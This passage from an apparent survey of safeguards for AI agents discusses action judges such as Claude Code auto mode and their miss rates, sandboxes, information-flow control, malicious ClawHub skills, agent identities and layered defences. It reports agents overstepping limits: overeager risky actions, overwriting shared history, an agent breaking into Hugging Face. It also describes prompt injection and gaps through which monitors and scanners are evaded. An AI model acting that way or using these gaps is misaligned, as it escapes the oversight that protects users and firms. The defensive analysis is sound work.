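Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detailed public figures for an action judge in commercial use. In auto mode, Claude Code runs file reads, searches and narrow types of command the user has approved in advance without review. It also edits files inside the project without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits. The judge reviews shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Auto mode suspends any user permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the judge.

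The judge is a two-stage cascade. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

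The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but by the formula for cascades, it also wrongly clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. With only 52 cases, the true overall miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore cannot argue for a bad action, and an instruction planted in a web page never reaches the judge directly. But this also means the judge cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up.

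In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, if an employee tells the office agent to "sort out" a supplier's account, it is unclear whether the agent may pay anything.

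Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios. The testers made the scenarios ambiguous on purpose, so the figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. They also found that many risky changes were made by editing project files. Those edits never reach the judge, so a more accurate judge would not catch them.

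Giving the judge more information about the agent's surroundings seems to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by supplying the judge with facts such as whether a code repository was public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all of Apollo's cases, including some that Anthropic had never seen.

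Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test provides little evidence of what the judge added. A similar judge had a clearer benefit in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

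### Human approval

A person can know things that no judge is given. An employee may remember that a supplier has changed banks, or that he never ordered the goods. But this helps only if he reads the approval prompt, and there is little good evidence that people do. Users approved 93% of Claude Code prompts in Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern safe commands.

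Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct evidence. Partway through a programming session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. They refused only six commands that auto mode allowed.

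The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee paying from the company account. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

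People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety. Still, the office agent might do better to show the employee one list of payees and amounts than to interrupt him at every step.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also advises users to run auto mode in an isolated environment, which still limits the agent when the judge makes a mistake.

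### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The office agent needs to read invoices and pay suppliers, but not to add new suppliers or open personnel files, so a firm can give it credentials that allow only the first two. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user. The surrounding software should enforce the rules even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

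A sandbox applies the same principle to a whole environment by restricting which folders the agent can read or change and which network addresses it can contact. If a planted instruction tells the office agent to upload the payroll to an unknown website, the upload fails because the sandbox has no route to that site.

Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer. Only NemoClaw sandboxed the whole agent and filtered its network traffic across all channels. IronClaw confined tools that the agent called directly, but not those it reached through a separate tool server. A sandbox with such an exception protects little if the agent can take the same actions through the unconfined tools.

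Even a complete sandbox can have openings that the firm needs. The office agent has to send email, so it can send the payroll file to the wrong person through the firm's own mail server. A messaging service likewise connects the agent to colleagues and strangers through one network address. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend restricting both the network addresses and the accounts an agent can contact.

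All four agents put every tool's output into the same context, the text the model reads to choose its next action, so one tool's output could influence how the agent used the next tool. A sandbox cannot prevent this, because the influence passes through the model inside it.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control restricts what each piece of data may influence. The software labels data by who may read it and how far to trust it, and the labels follow the data through the task. *SPA* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which the software combines the labels of everything the model has read and checks each tool call against the combined label. A confidentiality rule keeps sensitive data from unauthorised recipients, and an integrity rule keeps untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input.

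*APPA* (2026) writes a label as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is the level of trust. Two labels combine as

(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R*′, *t*′) = (*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′)).

When an agent combines data from two sources, the result may go only to people who were allowed to read both, and it is only as trustworthy as the less trusted source. Suppose the office agent reads a payroll file that only the finance director and a clerk may see, and then an email from a supplier. Its context now has two permitted readers and low trust. The agent cannot reply to the supplier, who is not a permitted reader, and it cannot make a payment if payments require high trust. These rules apply even if the model ignored the email, because the software doesn't determine what influenced the model.

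That strictness is awkward for an agent that pays invoices, because every invoice comes from outside. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, reduce the problem by keeping the untrusted text away from the model that directs the task. An invoice payment would work as follows:

1. The main agent receives the employee's request and needs an amount and an account number.
2. It starts a worker, which is a separate agent with its own context, to read the invoice.
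3. The worker opens the email and reads all of it, including any planted instruction.
4. If the worker tries to use a further tool with side effects, a validator checks the call.
5. The worker returns its answer in a fixed format, and ordinary code rejects anything that does not fit.
6. The main agent receives the two values, without the email, and makes the payment.

With the full defence, 0.78% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. With isolation but not the validator and other additions, 2.19% succeeded. Without attacks, the defended agent completed 64.36% of legitimate tasks, about the same as the 63.54% it completed without the defence.

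Wen and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to memory, because an ordinary agent rereads a planted instruction every time it chooses an action. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when they began at the first call and 5.88% when they began at the third. This pattern fits their explanation, though the tasks may have differed in other ways.

CaMeL, an older design, is stricter. One model plans the whole task from the user's request alone, and a second model reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. The software checks each tool call against the plan and the permitted flow of data. In the comparison by Sequeira and colleagues, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but also prevented most legitimate work.

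AgentSys does not stop the forged invoice, because the attacker's account number fits the required format and reaches the main agent as an ordinary value. A firm can close this gap by requiring account numbers to come from its own supplier register. The invoice could then still determine the amount the agent pays, but not the recipient.

### A refused connection as evidence

Limits can also help checks detect harm. If the office agent needs only three network addresses, an attempt to reach a fourth is a sign that something may be wrong, and the sandbox lets the firm observe the attempt without suffering the consequences. Many programs look for updates when they start, so the attempt may be innocent, and a judge has to weigh it alongside the rest of the evidence.

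In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an approval system called Caper on this idea. Their starting point is that a command's text may not reveal its effects. A standard command to clear out temporary files can delete old build files in one project and the source code in another, because each project has a separate file that defines what the command deletes. A judge that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

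Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment and runs the agent's command in a sandbox with no network access. It records which files the command read or changed and which connections it attempted. A judge compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the judge approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

In one recorded case, the agent ran a script whose name suggested it checked a project's software dependencies. The script read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside addresses, but the sandbox refused the connections. The judge blocked the command because a dependency check needed neither action. Without the sandbox, the judge might have seen this evidence only after the script had sent the credentials out.

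Wu and colleagues tested Caper on tasks that hid deletion or overwriting inside an ordinary-looking tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. Each dangerous task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked 1.0% of these. The judges that relied on text tended to block both versions or neither.

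On a broader set of tasks the advantage was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks compared with at least 14.8%. The researchers ran each task only once. They also replaced the model behind Claude Code's auto mode with one from OpenAI, so the auto mode result does not describe Anthropic's product.

This method works only for actions the software can undo. Caper can restore a deleted file from its saved copy, but it cannot recall a payment from another bank. The office agent could rehearse a payment only if the payment service offered a test mode, and even then the rehearsal would not show who owned the account.

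### Harm through permitted actions

An employee with a £5,000 payment limit can use the office agent to pay himself £900 against a false invoice. He has the authority to request the payment, the agent has permission to make it, and the sandbox has to allow traffic to the payment service. A lower limit would reduce the loss from each payment, and a monthly cap would limit repeat payments, but neither would detect the fraud.

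Judges at the agent level are also poorly suited to the false-invoice case. Agent-Sentry and Caper both assume an honest user and judge whether an action matches the user's request. Anthropic also leaves out dishonest users when it lists four causes of dangerous actions for auto mode, which are overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a model pursuing its own goals. The false-invoice action matches the request exactly, which makes a judge more likely to approve it. The firm needs a check that verifies the employee's claim, perhaps by requiring a delivery record or a second person's approval.

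Auto mode has some rules that a user's request cannot override. For example, the judge should never approve sending secrets outside the firm, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Such a rule works as a limit only if the judge recognises both the secret and the outside destination.

### Duties left undone

An agent can also cause harm by leaving something undone. It might decrypt a payroll file for a legitimate task and then fail to delete the readable copy. Every action it took was permitted, so a check that reviews actions one at a time has nothing to block, and a limit on the agent's actions cannot make it delete the copy.

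Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call these omissions unfulfilled obligations. They examined programming tasks in which the agent's code worked, and used a language model to label the causes of any security failure. A run could contain both an unfulfilled obligation and a forbidden action. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of runs contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%.

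The high rates partly reflect the type of work. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login but did not make the server reject expired sessions. Feng and colleagues count the missing check as an unfulfilled obligation, though a reviewer could equally call it insecure code. An office agent that writes no software may fail this way less often.

Current judges are bad at finding obligations that an agent has left unfulfilled. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models the full records of 240 runs, half of which had at least one unfulfilled obligation according to expert reviewers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of these obligations. Performance was worse when an obligation arose early in the run or when there were several at once. A judge that Feng and colleagues trained for the task found 57.52%. When they used a version of it to guide an agent, the share of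 tasks completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

Some checks also have to run at the end of the task. A judge can assess a payment before it happens, but it can detect a leftover temporary file only when the agent is about to finish. The office agent's software could run a list of closing checks at that point, before it lets the task end.

The firm can handle some duties without relying on the agent. A sandbox that erases its files after each task removes the decrypted payroll, and no one has to revoke a credential that expires after an hour. The missing check in the login system cannot be fixed automatically like this, because someone has to notice it first.

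## Safeguards outside the agent: registries, identities and shared monitoring

Every safeguard inside the office agent relies on evidence from one firm, and some harm leaves little trace there. A user can split a harmful job among several accounts so that each handles only an innocent-looking piece. A malicious add-on can reach thousands of agents, each of which records only one ordinary installation. An agent can also harm an outside party, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

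There are four main kinds of ecosystem-level safeguard:

| Safeguard | Who runs it | When it can first act | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of add-ons | A registry or marketplace | Around the time of publication | Anyone who installs from elsewhere |
| Agent identity | An issuer, and the services that check identities | Before a transaction | Agents that pose as people or use services that don't check |
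| Monitoring across accounts | Model providers, payment networks, websites | After several linked events | Users who spread their activity or run their own model |
| Incident sharing and revocation | Registries, issuers, security companies | After someone finds the harm | Victims who don't report and agents that don't check for notices |

Registries already screen add-ons, providers and banks monitor accounts, and security companies share information about incidents. An agent identity that any bank or website could verify is still mostly a proposal.

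### The OpenClaw marketplace

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a task. Most users get skills from ClawHub, a public registry. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious.

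One publisher accounted for many of the malicious skills on ClawHub. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes 314 skills from one account, all of which the company's analysis judged malicious. The skills posed as tools for jobs such as tracking finances or analysing social media. VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, examined one called "Yahoo Finance", and no engine flagged it. The package contained almost no code, but its setup instructions told the user to download and run a program from another site. Several engines recognised that program as malware when VirusTotal scanned it separately.

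The software company Red Hat describes the attack differently, as a sentence instructing the agent to send sensitive data to an outside server. VirusTotal's account is more reliable because it is first-hand, but in both accounts the harmful part of the package was ordinary prose.

### Why a file scanner misses prose

A traditional antivirus engine looks for signs of known malware. One method computes a fingerprint, a short string derived from a file's contents, and looks it up in a database. Changing one character in the file changes the fingerprint, so a newly written page of instructions matches nothing. Another method searches for sequences of code that appear in known malware, which a page of prose doesn't contain.

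A scanner could search for suspicious sentences instead, but "download this program and run it" also appears in the instructions for much legitimate software. Whether the instruction is dangerous depends on the linked program, which is not in the package. An attacker can also phrase the same instruction in many ways.

Suppose a skill for the office agent includes an instruction to send a copy of each invoice to a certain address "for archiving". This is useful if the address belongs to the firm's accountant, but theft if it belongs to a stranger. As with the employee's changed payment limit, it is impossible to tell which from the wording alone.

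### How ClawHub screens skills

After the February findings, OpenClaw announced a screening process that adds a language model to the antivirus check:

1. The registry packs the skill's files into one bundle and computes its fingerprint.
2. It looks for an existing analysis in VirusTotal's database and uploads the bundle if there is none.
3. A language model reads the instructions and scripts, and reports whether the skill downloads outside programs, reads sensitive data or tries to manipulate the agent.
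4. The registry approves a benign skill, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans every active skill again each day.

In this version, the scan ran after the author had published the skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version with more scanners and a check before the skill enters the catalogue. OpenClaw warned from the start that harmful instructions in natural language would not trigger a virus signature and that a clean scan did not mean a skill was safe.

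The daily scans exist because a skill can change. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of malicious skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, but there may be far fewer victims because one user can download a skill many times.

Some harmful skills also passed the new checks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five that the registry had not blocked. Two installed software that steals data. Another steered users towards financial products that paid its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations after installation without changing the skill, so a daily scan of the package would not detect the change. The checks' miss rate is unknown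 because nobody knows how many harmful skills the registry contained.

### How far the scanners agree

Scanners differ widely in the share of ClawHub skills they flag. In *Context Matters* (2026), the share ranged from 16.74% for a Cisco scanner to 41.93% for OpenClaw's own.

Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal looks mainly for malware in the bundled files. A static analyser matches risky patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed rules with a language model to examine a skill's instructions and the access it requests. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner.

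Much of the disagreement reflects what each scanner looks for. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry finally judged "malicious," and SkillSpector had flagged 14. SkillSpector had also flagged three-quarters of the 25,504 skills that the registry judged "suspicious." These verdicts are a poor measure of the scanners' accuracy because they come from a language model that received the scanners' results.

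More than a third of the skills in the registry (38%) are rated suspicious, and that number is itself a problem. A SkillSpector flag often means that a skill could do a lot of damage, not that anyone intends it to. Many users will probably learn to ignore the warnings rather than avoid that much of the catalogue.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the scanners with human judgment. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. Measured against these labels, the three scanners' miss rates were between 39% and 78%.

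These rates show that a clean scan is no substitute for review. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes the same argument and notes that nobody has published the share of dangerous skills that scanners find in the collection the paper uses. The rates do not measure how much malware gets through, however. The annotators flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, so a scanner could miss many of those skills and still be good at finding malware. The sample also came from only 276 skills that the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy, and it may not resemble the rest of the registry.

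There is little sign that users review the listings themselves. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days, and Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. About 85% of the skills they could read contained signs of privileged access, such as running commands or handling credentials. That figure includes many harmless skills, because the detector counted a web address as a sign of network access.

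### Add-ons that bypass the registry

A registry screens only the skills that pass through it, and OpenClaw users can also load skills from their own computers. A firm can close this gap by configuring its agents to install only approved skills. It can use the registry's screening results to decide which skills to approve, and the agent-level limit then blocks the rest.

Some marketplaces also screen add-ons for only some of their customers. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic scans Claude add-ons for malicious code only on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Smaller customers have to read the code themselves. If that is right, a ten-person firm with an office agent would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs to get the scan.

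Online tools are harder to screen than files because their owner can change them at any time. Many agents reach such tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Chu describes a case in which a compromised email server of this type secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. A check inside the agent would have seen a normal request to send an email, because the server added the attacker as a recipient afterwards. A digital signature can prove who published a tool, but a compromised publisher can also sign a malicious version.

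### Identities for agents and sub-agents

If a registry requires only a GitHub account to publish, a publisher it bans can open another account. A ban works better if the registry can tie the account to a person or company. The same applies to agents that make payments or sign contracts.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with three parts. Identity binding verifies a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate links a car to a driver. Certification adds claims that others can check, such as which tools the agent can use, and lets the certifier withdraw them. An agent ID holds this information for one instance of an agent, meaning a running copy with its own user, history and tools.

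An identity can also cover sub-agents if each delegation leaves a signed record. For the office agent, this might work as follows:

1. An issuer verifies the firm and gives the office agent a credential that names it.
2. The office agent delegates one payment to a sub-agent. The surrounding software signs a narrower credential that states the payee, the maximum amount and an expiry time.
3. The sub-agent presents both credentials to the bank.
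4. The bank checks the signatures, confirms that both credentials are still valid and compares the payment with their terms.
5. The bank stores the credentials with the payment so that an investigator can trace it back to the firm.

If *P*₀ is the set of actions the firm allows and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the sets stated in successive delegations, the last sub-agent may take only the actions in

*P*₀ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

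Each delegation can therefore narrow the agent's authority but not widen it. The bank can reject an impostor, an expired delegation or an excessive payment before any money moves.

The bank cannot detect a prompt injection this way. If a planted instruction causes the real office agent to pay a stranger, every signature is still genuine. Chu makes the same point about signed messages between agents, which prevent impersonation but don't stop a compromised agent from sending harmful messages. Verifying identity also doesn't show that an employee's invoice is false, but it helps an investigator find the employee afterwards, which may deter the fraud.

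Parts of such a system already exist. Banks must verify their customers, and an agent that uses someone's account normally leaves a record under that account. In May 2026, Red Hat described software that gives each agent its own cryptographic identity instead of a shared key and records the agent's tool calls. The company was still preparing to add this software to its AI platform. Such an identity helps a firm manage its own agents, but it becomes an ecosystem-level safeguard only when outsiders can check it. Chan and colleagues found no general system that lets agents authenticate one another the way users log in to a service.

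Adoption is the main obstacle, because an agent ID is useless to a bank that cannot read it. A malicious agent can also operate without an ID or pose as a human visitor. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could warn users and other agents about agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn about unencrypted websites. These warnings would put pressure on honest agents to identify themselves, but they would not expose an agent that convincingly imitates a person.

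### Monitoring across sessions and accounts

Identities also let monitors connect separate events. A monitor collects records, links those that share an account, device, payee or identity, and compares the pattern with normal activity. It can then block an action, delay it or escalate it to a person. A provider can also warn the customer whose agent is involved.

Different monitors have different evidence. A model provider can read text from all its customers, so it can connect the pieces of a divided task. A payment network has the payees and amounts but not the prompts that led to the payments. A website operator can see the requests that reach the site but may not know whether a person or an agent sent them.

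One of the skills Unit 42 found enrolled many agents in a scheme that pooled their cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. Payment records matter in such cases because the wallet's records would show contributions from many agents, which no single user could see from their own agent's activity.

Monitoring of this kind can detect a pattern only after several events. Suppose a payment network blocks a new payee once *k* firms have tried to pay it in one day. The first *k* − 1 payments go through. If *k* is 10 and the average payment is £900, the fraudster collects £8,100 before the block. A lower threshold would reduce the loss but also block more honest businesses, since a new supplier that signs up ten customers in a day produces the same pattern. The fraudster can also divide the payments among several bank accounts, and the network then needs another way to link them, such as a common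 owner.

Some attacks on a single agent also take more than one session. An attacker may plant text that an agent saves to memory and acts on weeks later. Chu points out that the first session contains an ordinary-looking save and the second an ordinary-looking lookup. A firm can connect the two only if it keeps detailed logs across sessions. Chu cites one study in which fewer than 20% of business deployments had any monitoring across sessions. In another, every agent framework tested lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to reconstruct what caused an action.

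Providers monitor across conversations, for example through OpenAI's safety context for Astra. Banks have screened payments for fraud since long before AI agents existed. There is little public evidence of how well either kind of monitoring works against harm by agents. None of the ten security benchmarks Chu reviewed tests an attack that continues from one session to another.

A determined user can avoid a provider's monitoring by dividing the work among several providers, or escape it altogether by running an openly available model on his own hardware. He has more trouble avoiding the parties his agent acts on, so for financial harm, their monitoring is harder to escape than the provider's. Someone who wants to steal from a bank's customers, for example, has to deal with a bank whichever model he uses.

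### Sharing incidents and revoking access

A company that discovers a threat protects others only if they hear about it and act. For example, a company that finds a malicious skill reports it to the registry, which confirms the report and blocks downloads. Users who already have the skill then stop using it and replace any credentials it may have stolen.

ClawHub can already do the early steps. After Unit 42 reported the five harmful skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts named in the report. Palo Alto Networks also shared the findings with other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, security companies that use such reports to protect their customers. But deleting a listing does not clean the computers that have already downloaded the skill, and some of the early malware kept running after the user had removed the skill.

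The number of copies in circulation depends on how fast people act. If users install a skill *r* times a day, someone takes *t*₁ days to discover the harm, and the registry takes *t*₂ days to block the skill, the number of copies installed is

*r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

At 200 installations a day, a harmful skill that goes unnoticed for 20 days and takes another day to block will be installed 4,200 times. Blocking it faster could prevent at most 200 of those installations, while discovering it a week earlier would prevent 1,400.

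On ClawHub, some of the longest delays came after discovery. The security company JFrog publicly identified one of the five skills in March 2026, but users could still download it in mid-May. A server used in the original attacks was still running more than three months after researchers first exposed it, and new malicious skills were still connecting to it. Better detection would not have shortened either delay, because the information was already public.

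A firm can act on a warning only if it knows what its agents have installed. Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials", a list of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including its model, standing instructions and tools. Each tool's entry would record its version, fingerprint, permissions and latest security review. The office agent's owner could then check in minutes whether the agent used a skill named in a new warning. However, there is no agreed standard for these lists.

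Chan and colleagues also propose channels for people and agents to report incidents, and rollback systems to undo an agent's actions. Rollbacks can help the first firm that adopts them, while a shared reporting system becomes more useful as more firms join. Firms may be reluctant to join, because reporting an incident can damage their reputation or expose them to legal claims.

### Gaps in the published defences

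Chu's survey of 116 research papers gives a rough map of where researchers have proposed defences. It sorts them by the seven layers of Chu's scheme and by four timescales: within one model call, within one session, across sessions, and slower or dormant threats. The slowest group includes gradual changes in behaviour and hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger. Of the 28 combinations, seven have no published defence:

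| Layer | Timescales without a defence |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | Within one session; across sessions; slow or dormant |
| Tool execution | Slow or dormant |
| Coordination between agents | Slow or dormant |
| Ecosystem | Across sessions; slow or dormant |

Most of the defences protect the foundation model, memory and tool execution, and address the two shorter timescales. Research on attacks is similarly concentrated. Only 6.3% of Chu's classifications concern the two longer timescales in the coordination, ecosystem and governance layers, although Chu considers those threats the most severe.

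The map is approximate. Chu classified all the papers alone and does not claim that any count is more accurate than plus or minus one. The text also describes the foundation model as well covered within one session, but the list of gaps shows no defence there. Chu counts documented attacks in three of the seven gaps but elsewhere reports six papers on slow or dormant threats to the foundation model, so the correct number is probably at least four.

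The survey covers mainly academic papers, so a gap in the map also doesn't mean that nobody has deployed a defence. ClawHub's daily scans, for example, give some protection against a skill that becomes malicious later. The map can overstate protection too, because Chu counts a defence if its designers claim to address a threat, whether or not it works. Chu suggests that the agent bill of materials would help close the gaps, but the survey's table shows it covering only the two shorter timescales, where the ecosystem layer already has defences.

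### Privacy and control

Verified identities and shared monitoring both create records of what people do. An office agent's activity can reveal a firm's suppliers, finances and plans, and a personal agent's can reveal its user's health or politics. If every action carries a verified identity, anyone who holds the records, steals them or obtains them through a court can reconstruct much of a person's life.

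Chan and colleagues reply that an agent can be linked to a person's identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name and release it only to authorised parties, such as during a legal dispute. A website might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. This would protect users from the websites they visit, but it would make the intermediary's records more valuable to thieves and governments. So the reply is convincing only if the intermediary keeps few records, deletes them early and faces strict rules about disclosure.

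Participants in shared monitoring can reveal less by sharing only what others need. The office agent's owner can warn other firms about a fraudulent payee by sending the account number without the invoice, the amount or the employee's name. A harmful task divided among several providers is harder to detect privately, because the pieces look harmless until someone puts them together.

The other objection is that these safeguards give their operators power over other businesses. A registry that can block a skill can put its publisher out of business, and an identity issuer that can revoke an agent's credential can shut it out of every service that requires one. An operator that also sells agents would have a motive to treat competitors harshly. Honest mistakes can also do serious damage. When OpenClaw introduced scanning, it expected some false alarms and told publishers to email the company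 for a review, but the same company would judge the appeal.

Competing issuers, published reasons and independent appeals would reduce this power but would slow revocation. A registry could compromise by suspending a skill at once and giving its publisher a quick hearing. Chan and colleagues describe identity binding as the ability to link an agent to a person, which need not be mandatory. A voluntary scheme lets people stay anonymous, but most of the people it is meant to catch would not join.

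The case for requiring agents to have an identity is strongest where an action can do serious harm and the other party already knows who the customer is. A bank has already verified the office agent's owner, so requiring an identity for payments would reveal little new information, and it would help the bank trace fraud. Requiring an identity for reading public web pages would expose far more about ordinary users and prevent much less harm.

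## Whether layers miss the same cases

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for layering safeguards because no single safety technique is reliable enough on its own, and notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core principles. But even an accurate second layer adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. If two checks both recognise crude forgeries and both miss convincing ones, a firm that runs both is hardly safer than a firm that runs one.

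### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for stacking has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each layer catches some of the harmful cases.
2. The layers miss cases independently, so a case that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
3. The joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that gets past every layer, is therefore the product of the separate miss rates.

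For *n* layers with miss rates *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the joint miss rate as

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

If layers miss cases independently, two that each miss 10% of harmful cases would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. A firm could then get excellent protection by combining mediocre layers.

A developer can check the first premise by testing each layer alone, but checking the second requires running the layers on the same cases and counting the misses they share. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, report that security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards but had not measured shared misses for any pair of safeguards around a language model.

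They also give an exact formula for two layers whose misses may be related. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the layers' miss rates on the same set of harmful cases, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The joint miss rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the simple product, and the second corrects it for correlation. If the misses are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the correction disappears. If the layers miss exactly the same cases, *ρ* is 1. For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives:

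| Correlation between misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.2, which many researchers would call weak, nearly triples the joint miss rate compared with independence. The top row shows that two layers can also miss fewer cases together than independent layers would. At a correlation of −0.11, the lowest possible for these miss rates, each layer catches everything the other misses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) therefore argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that independence is the wrong goal for designers who can choose what each layer is good at.

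### Two ways to connect the layers

The formula describes a stack in which every layer checks every case and any layer may block it. A harmful case then gets through only if all the layers miss it. In a cascade, a miss by the first check is final, and the second can wrongly clear what the first flagged, so one miss is enough. If *J* is the joint miss rate from the formula above, the cascade's miss rate is

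*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *J*.

This gives the same result as the earlier cascade formula, which used the second check's miss rate on only the cases that reach it. For two checks that each miss 10%, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| Correlation between misses | Any layer may block | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between the layers' misses raises the miss rate of the first arrangement and lowers that of the cascade. A cascade always misses at least as many cases as its first check would alone, so its purpose is to reduce false alarms and running costs.

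Real stacks often combine a cascade with checks that always run. The office agent's rule layer and judge form a cascade, so the judge never examines a payment to a familiar account, even if the amount is wrong. The payment limit applies to every payment, whatever the other layers decided.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether layers miss cases independently, using 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a file. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions a safeguard should block. Yang ran five checks on every action. One was a rule layer of 174 text patterns, and the other four used three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as judges. The judges saw the proposed action but not the user's request, so the test concerned actions that are dangerous in themselves.

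The results for two pairs of checks were very different:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Shared misses if independent | Shared misses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | About 8 of 560 (1.4%) | 7 of 560 (1.3%) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% each | About 6 of 560 (1.1%) | 29 of 560 (5.2%) |

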